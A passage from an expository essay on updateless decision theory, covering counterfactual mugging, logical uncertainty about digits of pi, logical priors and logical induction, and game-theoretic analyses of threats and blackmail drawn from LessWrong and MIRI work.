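E[U given do(D = d) and your observation],

where "do" means setting a node by hand. An updateless version of CDT picks the rule r that maximises

E[U given do(R = r)].

Between these lie two mixed cases, and the mugging separates all four. Setting your act by hand erases the arrow from your rule, so the forecast stays as it was, favourable with some probability q. Setting your rule changes the act and the forecast together. With a perfect Omega, the expected gains in dollars are:

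| What you choose | Taking tails as given | Without conditioning on the coin |
|---|---|---|
| An act | Pay −100, refuse 0 | Pay 5,000q − 50, refuse 5,000q |
| A policy | Pay −100, refuse 0 | Pay 4,950, refuse 0 |

Paying is the better choice only in the bottom right cell. Someone who chooses a policy but takes tails as given still refuses, and so does someone who ignores the coin but assumes his act has no bearing on the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes to conclude that an agent must make both changes to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act. They prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because choosing a policy while still conditioning on the observation rarely changes what one does.

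In terms of the graph, Dai's first algorithm set one entry of the agent's rule. It chose only a single output, but that output was the value of S on the input "tails" wherever anybody computes it, including inside Omega's forecast, so the agent still paid Omega.

A causal theorist can object that the bottom row treats the rule as something you can still set, although Omega examined it before you knew there was a game. If your rule at that time was to refuse, nothing you do now will change what Omega saw. The graph shows which calculation leads to the conclusion that you should pay, but not why you should prefer that calculation.

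Whether an agent updates is a separate matter from how it traces the consequences of its choice. MacDermott and colleagues consider three ways of tracing them: by evidence, by physical causation, and by logical dependence, where changing the output of a computation changes it everywhere. Logical dependence is the basis of functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed after TDT. In their transparent Newcomb's problem, the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time and puts $1 million in the second box if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Under all three theories, agents that update take both boxes and can expect about $11,000. Updateless agents leave the $1,000 if they see the million and take it otherwise, so they can expect $990,010.

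The theories divide differently when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent cooperates under the evidential and functional theories and defects under the causal theory. Updating makes no difference here because the players have observed nothing to update on.

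A transparent box can also make a story inconsistent. Suppose someone resolves to take one box only if he sees that the million is missing. A Predictor that fills the box whenever it expects him to take one box will then be wrong whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the Predictor forecast how he would respond to one particular observation, which makes the forecast depend on his rule instead of his eventual act. Nesov's Omega already works this way. On heads, it forecasts what you would do on tails, and you never see a forecast that you could defy.

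An agent using FDT must know what would happen if a computation had a different output, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn this from observation and experiment. An updateless form of EDT needs only correlations, which an agent can observe. It is unclear whether UDT is closer to FDT or to updateless EDT. LessWrong's page places it on the evidential side, while MacDermott and colleagues group it with FDT, noting that neither theory has a formal definition that would settle the question.

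### Rewriting yourself

UDT's supporters say that rival theories such as CDT and EDT make agents dynamically inconsistent. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes commit in advance to a different choice from the one it will make when the time comes. LessWrong's page on UDT compares such an agent to a person who plans to get up early and then keeps pressing the snooze button. That person does so because he discounts delayed rewards in an unstable way, but followers of CDT and EDT will disagree with their earlier selves about how to respond to Omega even if they are perfectly patient.

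Yudkowsky's argument from self-modification applies here. If a CDT or EDT agent can edit its own code and expects a visit from Omega next week, it will rewrite itself to pay, provided the edit costs less than the $4,950 it expects to gain. CDT and EDT therefore recommend running code that doesn't follow them. A UDT agent has no reason to make the edit, because it would already pay. *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that this matters in practice to designers of AI systems, because an inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself and such modification is risky.

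UDT passes this test almost by definition, but agents that follow rival theories can rewrite themselves to pass it without fully adopting UDT. A CDT agent will rewrite itself to pay only those Omegas that have not made their forecast by the time of the edit, and an EDT agent will rewrite itself to pay only those whose coin it has not yet seen. UDT pays the others too. The rewritten agents' behavior therefore depends on the date of the edit, which looks arbitrary, but neither agent would choose to remove that dependence.

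Even where the edit is plainly worth making, that may show only that it is rational to become a payer. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2021) calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it in a hypothetical choice among whole plans, and "rationally implementable" if, at each point, you could rationally do what the plan then requires. According to both CDT and EDT, the plan to pay on tails is choosable before Omega's forecast but not implementable, because both theories forbid paying after tails. Inferring that paying is rational because the edit is worth making therefore requires the principle that every choosable plan is implementable. Schwarz found that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle in a version of Newcomb's problem with a coin, so a causal theorist may reject the principle and keep the theory.

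An analogy supports the causal theorist. If an eccentric offered $10,000 to anyone who believed that the moon is hollow, it would be rational to take a pill that produced the belief, but the money would not be evidence for the belief. Similarly, the edit causes Omega to make a favourable forecast, while the payment causes only the loss of $100. Those who would pay can answer that we judge beliefs by evidence but acts by how well things go for the agent. Omega also rewards anyone who would pay, whatever their reasons, so being a payer means only that one would pay in the relevant circumstances. This weakens the analogy, but it leaves open whether "how well things go" means on average over both branches or in the branch where the agent now finds itself.

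MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent can have the benefits of precommitment without ever having precommitted. Partway through the problem, it works out what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, and does it. This is persuasive in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because an agent who reasons this way will usually see a million dollars that it is about to take home. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who reasons this way after tails hands over money and can justify doing so only by the policy's average payoff.

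One could instead keep the verdict but change the reason for it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that such choices involve something like cooperating with your past self, which is a consideration outside decision theory. You could then grant that refusing maximises expected utility and pay anyway, as people keep promises that have become inconvenient. But Nesov's victim never promised anything, so his loyalty to his past self would have to be strong enough to make him honour a commitment he merely would have made.

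An agent that updates may also pay if it suspects that it is part of Omega's forecast. Suppose that on heads, Omega makes its forecast by simulating you and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. When you hear "tails", you might be the real person after tails or the simulated person after heads. If you think these equally likely, and the simulated person cares about the real one's money, paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 even under CDT, since the simulation's answer causes the reward. But this works only if Omega's method involves somebody who could be you. If Omega based its forecast on a study of your character, you would have no such reason to doubt that you were the real person.

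### Caring about the other branch

In the examples so far, the prior describes uncertainty, which is why it is odd to keep using it after the uncertainty has gone. Dai came to favour a different reading. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, from December 2009, compares four accounts of the weights an agent puts on possible worlds. They might be beliefs about which single world is real or, if all possible worlds are real, beliefs about which one the agent is in. They might measure how real each world is. Or all possible worlds might be real, and the weights might measure how much the agent cares about each.

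The last reading is possible because decision theory uses probabilities only by multiplying them by utilities. If you double a world's probability and halve the utility of everything that happens in it, every choice stays the same. So a person's choices don't reveal how much of the product is belief and how much is concern. Dai's August 2009 post had already described the weights on programs as part of the agent's preferences.

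On this reading, you learn from seeing tails where you are and therefore what you can affect, but you still care just as much about what happens on heads. Similarly, learning that you live in Leeds is no reason to care less about your brother in Lyon. If you pay $100 on tails, someone on heads gets $10,000, and you care about that person as much as yourself. Paying then looks like ordinary generosity, or prudence if you regard the person on heads as yourself. Dai also thought that this reading fitted his view of updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

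The caring reading has a drawback. Nesov made his coin deterministic to exclude any counterpart who really collects the $10,000, but this reading brings the counterpart back by counting worlds that differ from ours in any possible respect. Dai suggested taking as a default the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. He allowed that people who can't believe this can still care directly about what happens in merely possible worlds. They would then be paying $100 for the sake of somebody who doesn't exist.

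A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if the weights are up to you, you shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as you wish. Dai replied that people do not in fact have such a prior. They care about other worlds too and want to make those better. He asked whether the commenter, once convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. The commenter agreed this was a good point, but still felt that his memories of wishing for things and not getting them were evidence about which world he was in.

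Dai's reply explains why most of us will not slide into wishful thinking, but it gives no grounds for saying that those who do are mistaken. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi 2026) describes a person who gives a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. If priors measure concern, this person may just care a lot about worlds with Bigfoot next door. Matolcsi finds it unsatisfying to treat the estimate as a matter of taste, like preferring chocolate to vanilla. Dai admitted that his reading adds one more hard problem about values, which may never be solved. He leaned towards it because all four accounts contain something arbitrary, and we tolerate arbitrariness more readily in values than in beliefs. A 2022 post, *What does probability really mean*, reports that many people on LessWrong seem to prefer the same reading, though its author has reservations.

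This reading changes the disagreement over the mugging. Someone who refuses to pay may care only about the branch he is in. If so, he has made no error of reasoning, and UDT applied to his preferences does not require him to pay. One can still point out that he cared about both branches before the toss and stopped caring about one when he saw the coin. But a change in preferences is a much less obvious fault than a mistake about probabilities.

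### Keeping a secret

The high/low card game in *Embedded Agency*, where Alice loses p² dollars if Bob puts probability p on her card being high, needs neither an honest Omega nor other worlds. Bob has losses of his own, which are p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he really believes that the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is

(1 − b) × p² + b × (1 − p)²,

which is smallest when p = b, so he does best by stating what he believes.

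Suppose they play once, and Bob knows Alice's policy. She has four policies to choose from if she doesn't randomise:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a high card | Loss with a low card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only low cards | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show only high cards | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Always show the card | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |

The last three policies cost the same because Bob always ends up knowing the card.

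Randomising doesn't help her either. Bob's honest estimates must average one half, since half the cards are high, and the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Alice's expected loss is therefore

0.25 + the variance of p.

The more Bob's opinion varies, in either direction, the more she loses on average. If she shows half of her low cards, for example, her average loss is 33 cents. She can keep the variance at zero only by never showing a card.

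When Alice sees that her card is low, she is in the same position as the victim in Nesov's problem. If she follows CDT or EDT, she will show the card once she has updated, so an agent known to follow either theory cannot keep a high card secret. If she follows UDT, she will hide it. Many people similarly decline to discuss their health even while they are well, so that their silence will reveal nothing if they fall ill.

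This game requires a more accurate predictor than Nesov's does. Suppose Bob is unsure whether Alice hides all her cards or shows the low ones, and gives her true type a probability of a. When he sees no card, he puts the probability of a high one at 1/(1 + a) if she hides everything, and at 1/(2 − a) if she shows her low cards. Hiding everything then costs her 1/(1 + a)² on average, and showing low cards costs half of 1/(2 − a)². Hiding is better only if a is above about 0.76, so she should show her low cards to a less accurate predictor, whereas Nesov's Omega needed an accuracy of just over one half. Much of the difference comes from the stakes, since Alice gives up 25 cents to save at most 75, while Omega offers a hundred times what it asks for.

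Alice can compare her policies because she knows before the deal that there are two cards and two things she can do with each. *Embedded Agency* warns that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. An agent that is much smaller than the world around it will sometimes have to consider possibilities that its prior did not contain, and it will not have chosen a policy for those in advance.

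## When the coin is a mathematical fact, 2009 to 2018

An agent can know all the relevant rules without having worked out what follows from them. Anyone can look up a formula for pi, but few people know its 10,000th decimal digit. In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with that digit.

Omega tells you it has just found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the even case. Nesov called this logical counterfactual mugging. As in the original problem, Omega's decision to play does not depend on the digit's value.

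If you have not calculated the digit, you have no more reason to expect an even one than an odd one, so each has a probability of one half and a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. But the other branch is now impossible, because any description of a world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd contains a contradiction. Nesov's first coin was deterministic, so heads was never going to come up either, but you can describe without contradiction a world in which a slightly different flick of the thumb produced heads. Someone who pays in the pi version for the sake of the person who would have collected the $10,000 is paying for a person who could not have existed.

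The earlier standpoint is different too. Before a coin toss, you have to wait and observe the result, but before a calculation you could find the answer just by working it out. Uncertainty about something you could work out without further observation is called "logical uncertainty". Nesov wanted his example to destroy the intuition that a coin could land either way while a mathematical truth could not be otherwise. He thought that, for someone making a decision, what "could" happen is whatever they have to plan for before they know the answer, which includes digits as well as coin tosses.

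### Calculating the digit first

Nesov's post grew out of an argument about whether to act on your own arithmetic. Another LessWrong reader had suggested working out the digit when Omega asks and paying only if it is odd, which seems to beat always paying. If the digit is odd, Omega's simulation of you will discover this and pay, so you receive $10,000. If it is even, you will discover that and keep your $100. Your average gain is $5,000.

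Nesov replied that Omega works out what you would do if the digit were even, not what you will do in reality. To show the difference, he switched to the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and imagined you as a program with a procedure, Pi(n), that calculates the nth digit. Your rule is to pay if Pi(10001) is odd. Omega takes your program, replaces the test "is Pi(10001) odd?" with the answer "no", and runs the result. The altered program doesn't pay, so you get nothing, even though the digit is odd.

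The value of each policy therefore depends on how Omega makes its forecast. The expected gains below are based on a probability of one half each for odd and even.

| Policy | Omega tells the simulated you "even" and changes nothing else | Omega also changes the result of your calculation to "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

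Omega's question in the middle column has a definite answer. As a commenter on the post pointed out, Omega can answer "what would you do if you were told that the digit is even?" just by running your program on that input. But only people who can't check the digit in time have to pay in reality to get the reward. Someone who can check it doesn't need to, because a simulation of him will notice that it has been told something false.

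In the right-hand column, checking doesn't help, but it is harder to say what Omega is doing. The same commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the parity of 0 instead of a digit of pi, and what it would mean to work out what someone would do if 0 were odd. He concluded that such questions have no objective answer. Omega's result would depend on the details of its program, and anyone who knew those details would rewrite himself to get the result that earned the reward. So no decision procedure could satisfy every possible Omega without giving the agent using it a reason to change it.

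Nesov answered that some facts are easier to isolate than others. The program gets all its information about the digit from Pi(n), so Omega has to make its change only there. The parity of 0 affects nearly everything a mind does with numbers, so it would be much harder to change, though he thought the same idea applied. The distinction helps, but a careful agent might calculate the digit with two unrelated formulas and compare the results, and Omega would then have to find and alter both.

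Dai suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require believing that mathematics could have been different. If Omega makes its forecasts by altering your program and running it, then when your calculation comes out "even", you can't tell whether the digit is even or you are the altered copy. So you don't know the digit, and you should act accordingly. An updating agent may pay in the original puzzle because it doubts what it is told, but here it would have to doubt its own arithmetic.

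### A prior over arithmetic

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, argues that a consistent agent may have to pay even when the digit is obvious to it. In the post's example, an AI has to write a program, P, to face the logical mugging on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but P will have all the computing power it needs to do so. Any winnings go to the AI.

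All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked. Choosing a P that pays is therefore the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds the bet is well worth taking, so the AI writes a program that pays. When P runs, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, but it must still pay. To keep making the choices it would want a successor to make, the AI must also pay even when the digit is obvious. It needs a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that stays fixed no matter how much the AI later calculates.

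The post's author found this startling, and a commenter gave a reason to doubt it. A UDT agent that sees tails learns only which of its possible worlds it is in, but a digit of pi is the same in all of them. Learning the digit therefore changes the agent's estimate of what its policies are worth, and UDT has no rule for weighing the new estimate against the old one. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay.

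A workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley discussed the problem in September 2013. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the problem as a conflict between a "stupid" agent and its "smart" successor. The stupid agent can't calculate the digit and should agree to pay, while the successor finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and should apparently refuse.

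A logical prior also has to allow useful calculation. Suppose somebody offers you the same sums as a straight bet, with no forecast involved. Accepting blindly is worth $4,950, but calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $5,000. An agent that refused to learn digits of pi would therefore make $50 less on average. The workshop's remedy, taken from a proposal by Dai, was to let the agent choose which program to run next instead of which answer to give. By the logical prior, the best program calculates the digit in the straight bet but pays without calculating it in the mugging.

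### Supposing something false

To use a logical prior, you have to work out what would happen if the digit were odd and what would happen if it were even. One of these suppositions is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false mathematical statement. The 10,001st digit of pi is odd, so "the digit is odd or you pay" is true, because its first half is true. If we then suppose that the digit is even, the first half is false, so the second half must be true, and you pay. The same steps with "you refuse" in place of "you pay" prove that you refuse. An Omega that relied on such proofs could predict either that you pay or that you refuse.

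A deterministic program that knows its own code faces this difficulty in every choice, not just in puzzles about pi, because it will take only one of its options and the others are impossible. Suppose the program can take $5 or $10, and it proves that it will take the $5. Then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the program will not take the $10. If it acts on that statement, it will take the $5, as it proved it would.

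People reason fairly well about impossible suppositions. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false will mention non-modular elliptic curves, rather than say that everything would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares appealed to this ability in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They admitted that they had no satisfying account of it but regarded the gap as technical. Soares and Fallenstein had presented policy selection and reasoning about impossible suppositions as two promising directions for the field in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, they discussed one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search.

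Readers of the 2012 post had found a rule of the second kind, which is to trust the shorter proof. The argument that proves both "you pay" and "you refuse" must first prove that the digit is odd, which takes a very long proof for a distant digit. If your program contains a simple instruction to pay when the digit is even, the proof that you would follow it is short, so Omega should expect you to pay. One reader asked why an agent should lose the reward just because the digit also had a short proof. The post's author answered that a logical coin may need to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the "coin" were whether 1 equals 1, the agent would have known the result from the start and never wanted to commit itself.

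The MIRI workshop tried to turn this into a full logical prior, which it treated as a probability distribution over mathematical theories, including some inconsistent ones. Its first attempt built theories by adding one axiom at a time and rejecting any that led quickly to a contradiction. This could get stuck, because a statement and its negation might both lead quickly to contradictions. The second attempt scored each theory by the share of consistency checks it passed, and counted a conclusion as following from a supposition if it belonged to the best-scoring theory containing that supposition. This failed because the standard axioms of arithmetic then implied both that those axioms are consistent and that they are not.

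The third attempt used proof lengths. Take a theory such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and generate random valid proofs in it, with a probability that depends on their length. If a is an action and u a payoff, define

P(u given a) = (weight of proofs that a leads to u) ÷ (weight of proofs that a leads to any payoff).

The agent then averages over theories in which the digit is even and theories in which it is odd. Suppose each extra step halves a proof's weight. A sensible proof of 20 steps will then outweigh an absurd one of 60 steps by a factor of about a trillion, so the contradiction remains but does little harm. With suitable weights for the theories, this algorithm pays in the mugging and calculates the digit for a straight bet. But someone has to choose those weights. If the agent's designers already knew that the digit was even, they might start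 it with no weight on the odd theories, and it would then refuse to pay.

### A market in theorems

The workshop assigned even odds to the digit by hand. Standard probability theory cannot provide a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims an agent has not yet settled. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and since a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 without doing any calculation.

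*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) used this example to introduce a market-based method. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day, so 50 cents means 50 percent. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares according to whatever patterns they can detect. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

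A "logical inductor" is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept charging 80 cents for "the nth digit of pi is even", for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share in each. About half the digits are even, so it would collect 80 cents a time, pay out 50 cents on average, and profit without limit. The prices must therefore move towards 50 cents, unless some trader has a fast way to predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their construction combines more and more traders into one and sets the prices each day so that this combined trader has no reason to trade.

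This makes precise the claim that the digit is as good as a coin before you calculate it, but it does not determine what you should decide. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, since it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run. They also described its handling of impossible suppositions as unclear. Once the theorem-proving process reaches the digit, the price moves towards $1 or $0, just as an ordinary agent's probability moves towards 1 or 0 when it sees the coin.

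Scott Garrabrant described the consequence in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). He used random bits to separate it from the problem of impossible digits. An agent learns a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and takes either $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if a predictor who hasn't yet learned the bit expects the agent to take $5 on seeing 0. With a reward of $1,000, taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 is worth 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $1,010 = $507.50 on average, while always taking $10 is worth $10.

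An agent that decides by the latest prices of its logical inductor will learn to take the $10 every time. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't matter to the agent. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. UDT would return to the prior and choose the better policy, but Garrabrant pointed out that a logical inductor has no prior of the usual kind. A Bayesian agent's present beliefs are its prior plus its evidence, so one can remove the evidence. A logical inductor's prices depend on a history of trades and on which traders have grown rich, and there is no comparable way to remove one theorem from those prices.

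One attempted substitute was a "universal inductor", a reasoner that is uncertain about which mathematical theory it is dealing with. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this does not help because the inductor gives simple patterns high probability. The digits of pi are a very simple pattern, since a short program generates them all. A sequence that matches pi for a long time and then differs at one distant digit is far more complicated. A powerful universal inductor that has seen enough digits will therefore give the true continuation a high probability, so it will no longer assign the coin even odds by the time Omega makes its request.

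### Choosing from an early stage

Another approach lets the agent keep its knowledge but judges a strategy by its average result over many problems. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, from May 2017, considers a series of muggings that use successive digits of pi. An agent that always pays averages about $4,950 per digit, so it has a reason to pay even though it knows every digit. But if the series includes only the even digits, paying averages −$100, although the agent faces exactly the same request. The post notes that the choice of series plays much the same role as a prior.

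In December of that year the LessWrong writer abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using the market itself at two different times. Write Pₙ for its prices on day n, when the agent must act, and choose a much earlier day, f(n). The agent

1. lists policies, each of them a program that takes the prices Pₙ and returns an action,
2. picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the early prices on day f(n),
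3. runs that policy on Pₙ.

If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, for example, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 uses a policy chosen with the prices of about day 20. Those prices put the distant digit at close to 50 percent, so the agent adopts a policy of paying and keeps to it even after later prices have settled the digit. The agent can still use the information in the later prices, because its policy takes them as input. For an ordinary bet on the digit, it would choose a policy of accepting only if the later prices favour the bet.

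The agent pays if the digit is too hard for the market to work out by day f(n). To make it pay when the digit is easier, one has to pick an earlier day, and very early prices can be wildly wrong about everything else. abramdemski called the method a dirty trick because it works only if f is well chosen and offers no guidance on choosing it. Still, the method makes the smart agent's position less mysterious, because whether to pay when a digit is obvious becomes a question of how far back to go. For 1 = 1, one might have to go back to a stage at which the agent believed almost anything.

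There may be no right stage. The end of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that a decision problem looks different at each level of processing power and that none of these views has a special claim to be correct. Martín Soto put the trade-off more strongly in a later comment on the post. Prices can reflect too little information if they are too early, or too much if they are too late. To avoid both errors in every case, an agent would need to know in advance which information it wanted to ignore. It could learn this only by luck or by thinking about the information, which defeats the purpose.

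Later work has not removed this difficulty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a theory of choice for agents that can't calculate everything, including agents that bet on remote digits of pi. Such an agent keeps testing hypotheses about how to act and follows those that correctly predict high rewards. That is a reasonable way to learn from repeated decisions, but it gives the agent no evident reason to pay when it knows that this digit is even. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to how to assign probabilities to unproved statements, which is a narrower question than whether to keep using those probabilities after a proof is found.

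abramdemski became more optimistic about impossible suppositions, and in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* described the problem as "mostly settled", provided that some mathematics worked out. Others still regard a central piece as missing. *operationalizing fdt*, an Alignment Forum post, says that to work out which mathematical facts depend on which, an agent needs some way to forget the ones it already knows. The post has no specific proposal for this, and suggests that in practice one might rewind the agent to a past state or erase some of its logical arguments.

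## Threats instead of rewards: counterfactual terrorists and blackmail, 2009 to 2017

Nesov's Omega asks for $100 and offers $10,000. The argument for paying depends only on the sizes and probabilities of the two outcomes, so it should apply equally if Omega asks for something terrible, or threatens to do something terrible itself. "Counterfactual terrorist" is an informal label, with no standard formulation, for a predictor that threatens to harm you in one branch unless you would have complied with its demand in another.

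### Raising the price

In 2009, commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* began to make Omega's request worse. After one wrote that he would of course give a trustworthy Omega $100, another proposed a version in which Omega might have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence if the coin had come up differently, but instead asks you to murder 15 people. Somebody answered that he would do that too. Another reader had Omega offer, on heads, to fill ten regions the size of the observable universe with whatever humanity would want on reflection, but ask you, on tails, to blow up the region we live in. If all these regions are worth the same, agreeing gains an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 regions.

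One reply drew on Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions* to argue that the stakes cannot be raised in this way, because if Omega seems to be asking you to commit 15 murders, you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega.

This objection also applies to policies. If your rule is to kill whenever Omega seems to ask, you will also kill in every delusion that Omega is asking. Suppose Omega's secret would save a billion lives. A genuine game then saves about 500 million lives on average, and each delusion leads to 15 deaths, so the rule does harm overall only if delusions outnumber genuine games by more than about 33 million to one. They may well do so, since nobody has ever met Omega. But the objection weakens as the promised reward grows, because a larger reward outweighs more delusions.

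Other readers thought the reply dodged the question and asked what you should do if you are sane. One said that meeting Omega is less likely than having gone insane, so the same reasoning would excuse you from paying the $100. A reader who had accepted the murders conceded that he could trust Omega at such stakes only if his mind were changed in ways that would affect many of his other beliefs.

Yudkowsky preferred to change the setting. According to the LessWrong wiki's page on *Counterfactual Mugging*, he argued that intuition gives a different answer if Omega is a regular part of the environment. In this version, Omega has long kept such promises, other people face similar dilemmas, and nobody thinks you mad for believing in Omega. He found the choice much less uncomfortable in this setting, and inferred that some of what he had taken for a purely ethical constraint was social. The new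 setting may also make the choice easier because, in a world with many Omegas, people who agree to such requests would often collect the reward.

### The arithmetic of a threat

Now suppose the predictor does the harm itself. It tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 on tails. On heads, it does $10,000 of damage to your property unless it predicts you would have paid on tails. It predicts perfectly and tells the truth, and you first hear of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

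If it does this to everyone, a person who would comply loses $100 on tails and nothing on heads, an average of $50. A person who would refuse loses nothing on tails and $10,000 on heads, an average of $5,000. Complying is better by $4,950, the same margin as in Nesov's game. The two games are the same except that everyone is $10,000 poorer on heads, which doesn't change which policy is better.

The result changes if the threatener plays only with people it predicts will comply. Those people still lose $50 on average, but refusers lose nothing because the threatener never plays with them. The threatener also never has to do any damage, because everyone it plays with would have paid.

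You may not know which kind of threatener you will meet. Let f be the share of threateners that play with everyone, while the rest play only with people who would comply. Then

E(comply) = −50

E(refuse) = −5,000f

so complying is better only if f is above 1 percent.

| Who receives the threat | Average result if you would comply | Average result if you would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −$50 | −$5,000 |
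| Only people who would comply | −$50 | $0 |
| Everyone, from a share f of threateners; only compliers, from the rest | −$50 | −$5,000f |

The same reasoning about policies can therefore recommend paying a mugger and refusing a blackmailer, because the answer depends on whether the threat exists because of your policy. Nesov's Omega plays the game whether or not you would pay, as does a threatener that targets everyone. A selective threatener would leave you alone if your policy were to refuse.

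For a demand c and a harm H, the threshold is c/H. A threatener can therefore lower the threshold by threatening something worse, which is uncomfortable for anyone who chooses by policy. If it threatened $10 million of damage instead of $10,000, complying would be better as soon as one threatener in 100,000 played with everyone.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse all these threateners, because once the coin has landed tails, they lose nothing by refusing. They do as well as anyone can against selective threateners, but lose $5,000 on average to each of the others. A follower of UDT has to estimate f before any demand arrives. If he decides to refuse and then receives a demand, he can infer that this threatener plays with everyone, which makes f look like 1 and seems to favour complying. But if he would change his mind for that reason, he complies when asked, so selective threateners will approach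 him too.

### What a threat costs the person who makes it

The share of threateners that play with everyone will depend partly on how much carrying out a threat harms the threatener. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, analysed threats as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Ellsberg observed that threats are usually somewhat implausible, because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational. The threatener has to make the victim believe the threat anyway, as a nuclear power does when it tries to deter an attack.

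*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Two people own $10,000 each, and one has a button that would destroy all the other's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If he refuses, she would only lose money by pressing it, so he can ignore the threat if he knows that she follows CDT.

Suppose she can commit herself to pressing the button if he refuses. If the chance that he will pay is q, making the threat is worth

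1,000q − 500(1 − q)

dollars to her, which is positive only if q is above one third. If she knows that he will refuse, she loses $500 by threatening him. A threatener who wants only money and can predict her victims will therefore be selective. Those who threaten everyone must have some other motive, such as a reputation to build or a taste for destruction, or else be bad at predicting people. A bad predictor may even have an advantage, because a victim can't prevent the threat by being someone who refuses. Schelling's remark that it can pay to know less applies here.

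### Who commits first?

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. If it becomes public, each loses 100 units of utility. He can ask her for 10 units in return for his silence. The first number in each cell is his result and the second is hers.

| | She pays | She does not pay |
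|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

He can keep silent whatever she does, reveal the affair whatever she does, reveal it only if she pays, or reveal it only if she refuses. To choose among these policies, he works out how she would respond if she knew which one he had picked. She would pay only if he picked the last one. That policy earns him 10 units and the others earn him nothing, so he blackmails her.

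The harm the Baron would do to himself makes no difference, because he expects never to carry out the threat. Armstrong points out that the Baron could also threaten to sell his children into slavery and burn down his palace, and the calculation would be the same, provided he could commit himself to doing it.

In the model, the Baron has what Yudkowsky called a "superior epistemic vantage". He can make his choice depend on the Countess's, while she has to treat his policy as fixed and can only pay or refuse. Two people cannot both have this advantage over each other. But the Countess's brother might have it over the Baron, and could threaten to shoot him if he blackmails her.

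A commenter asked why the Countess couldn't have committed in advance never to pay. If she had, and the Baron knew it, his best response would be to stay silent, and neither of them would lose anything. Another commenter replied that whoever commits first wins. If the Baron has committed first, a commitment never to pay makes the Countess lose 100 units instead of 10.

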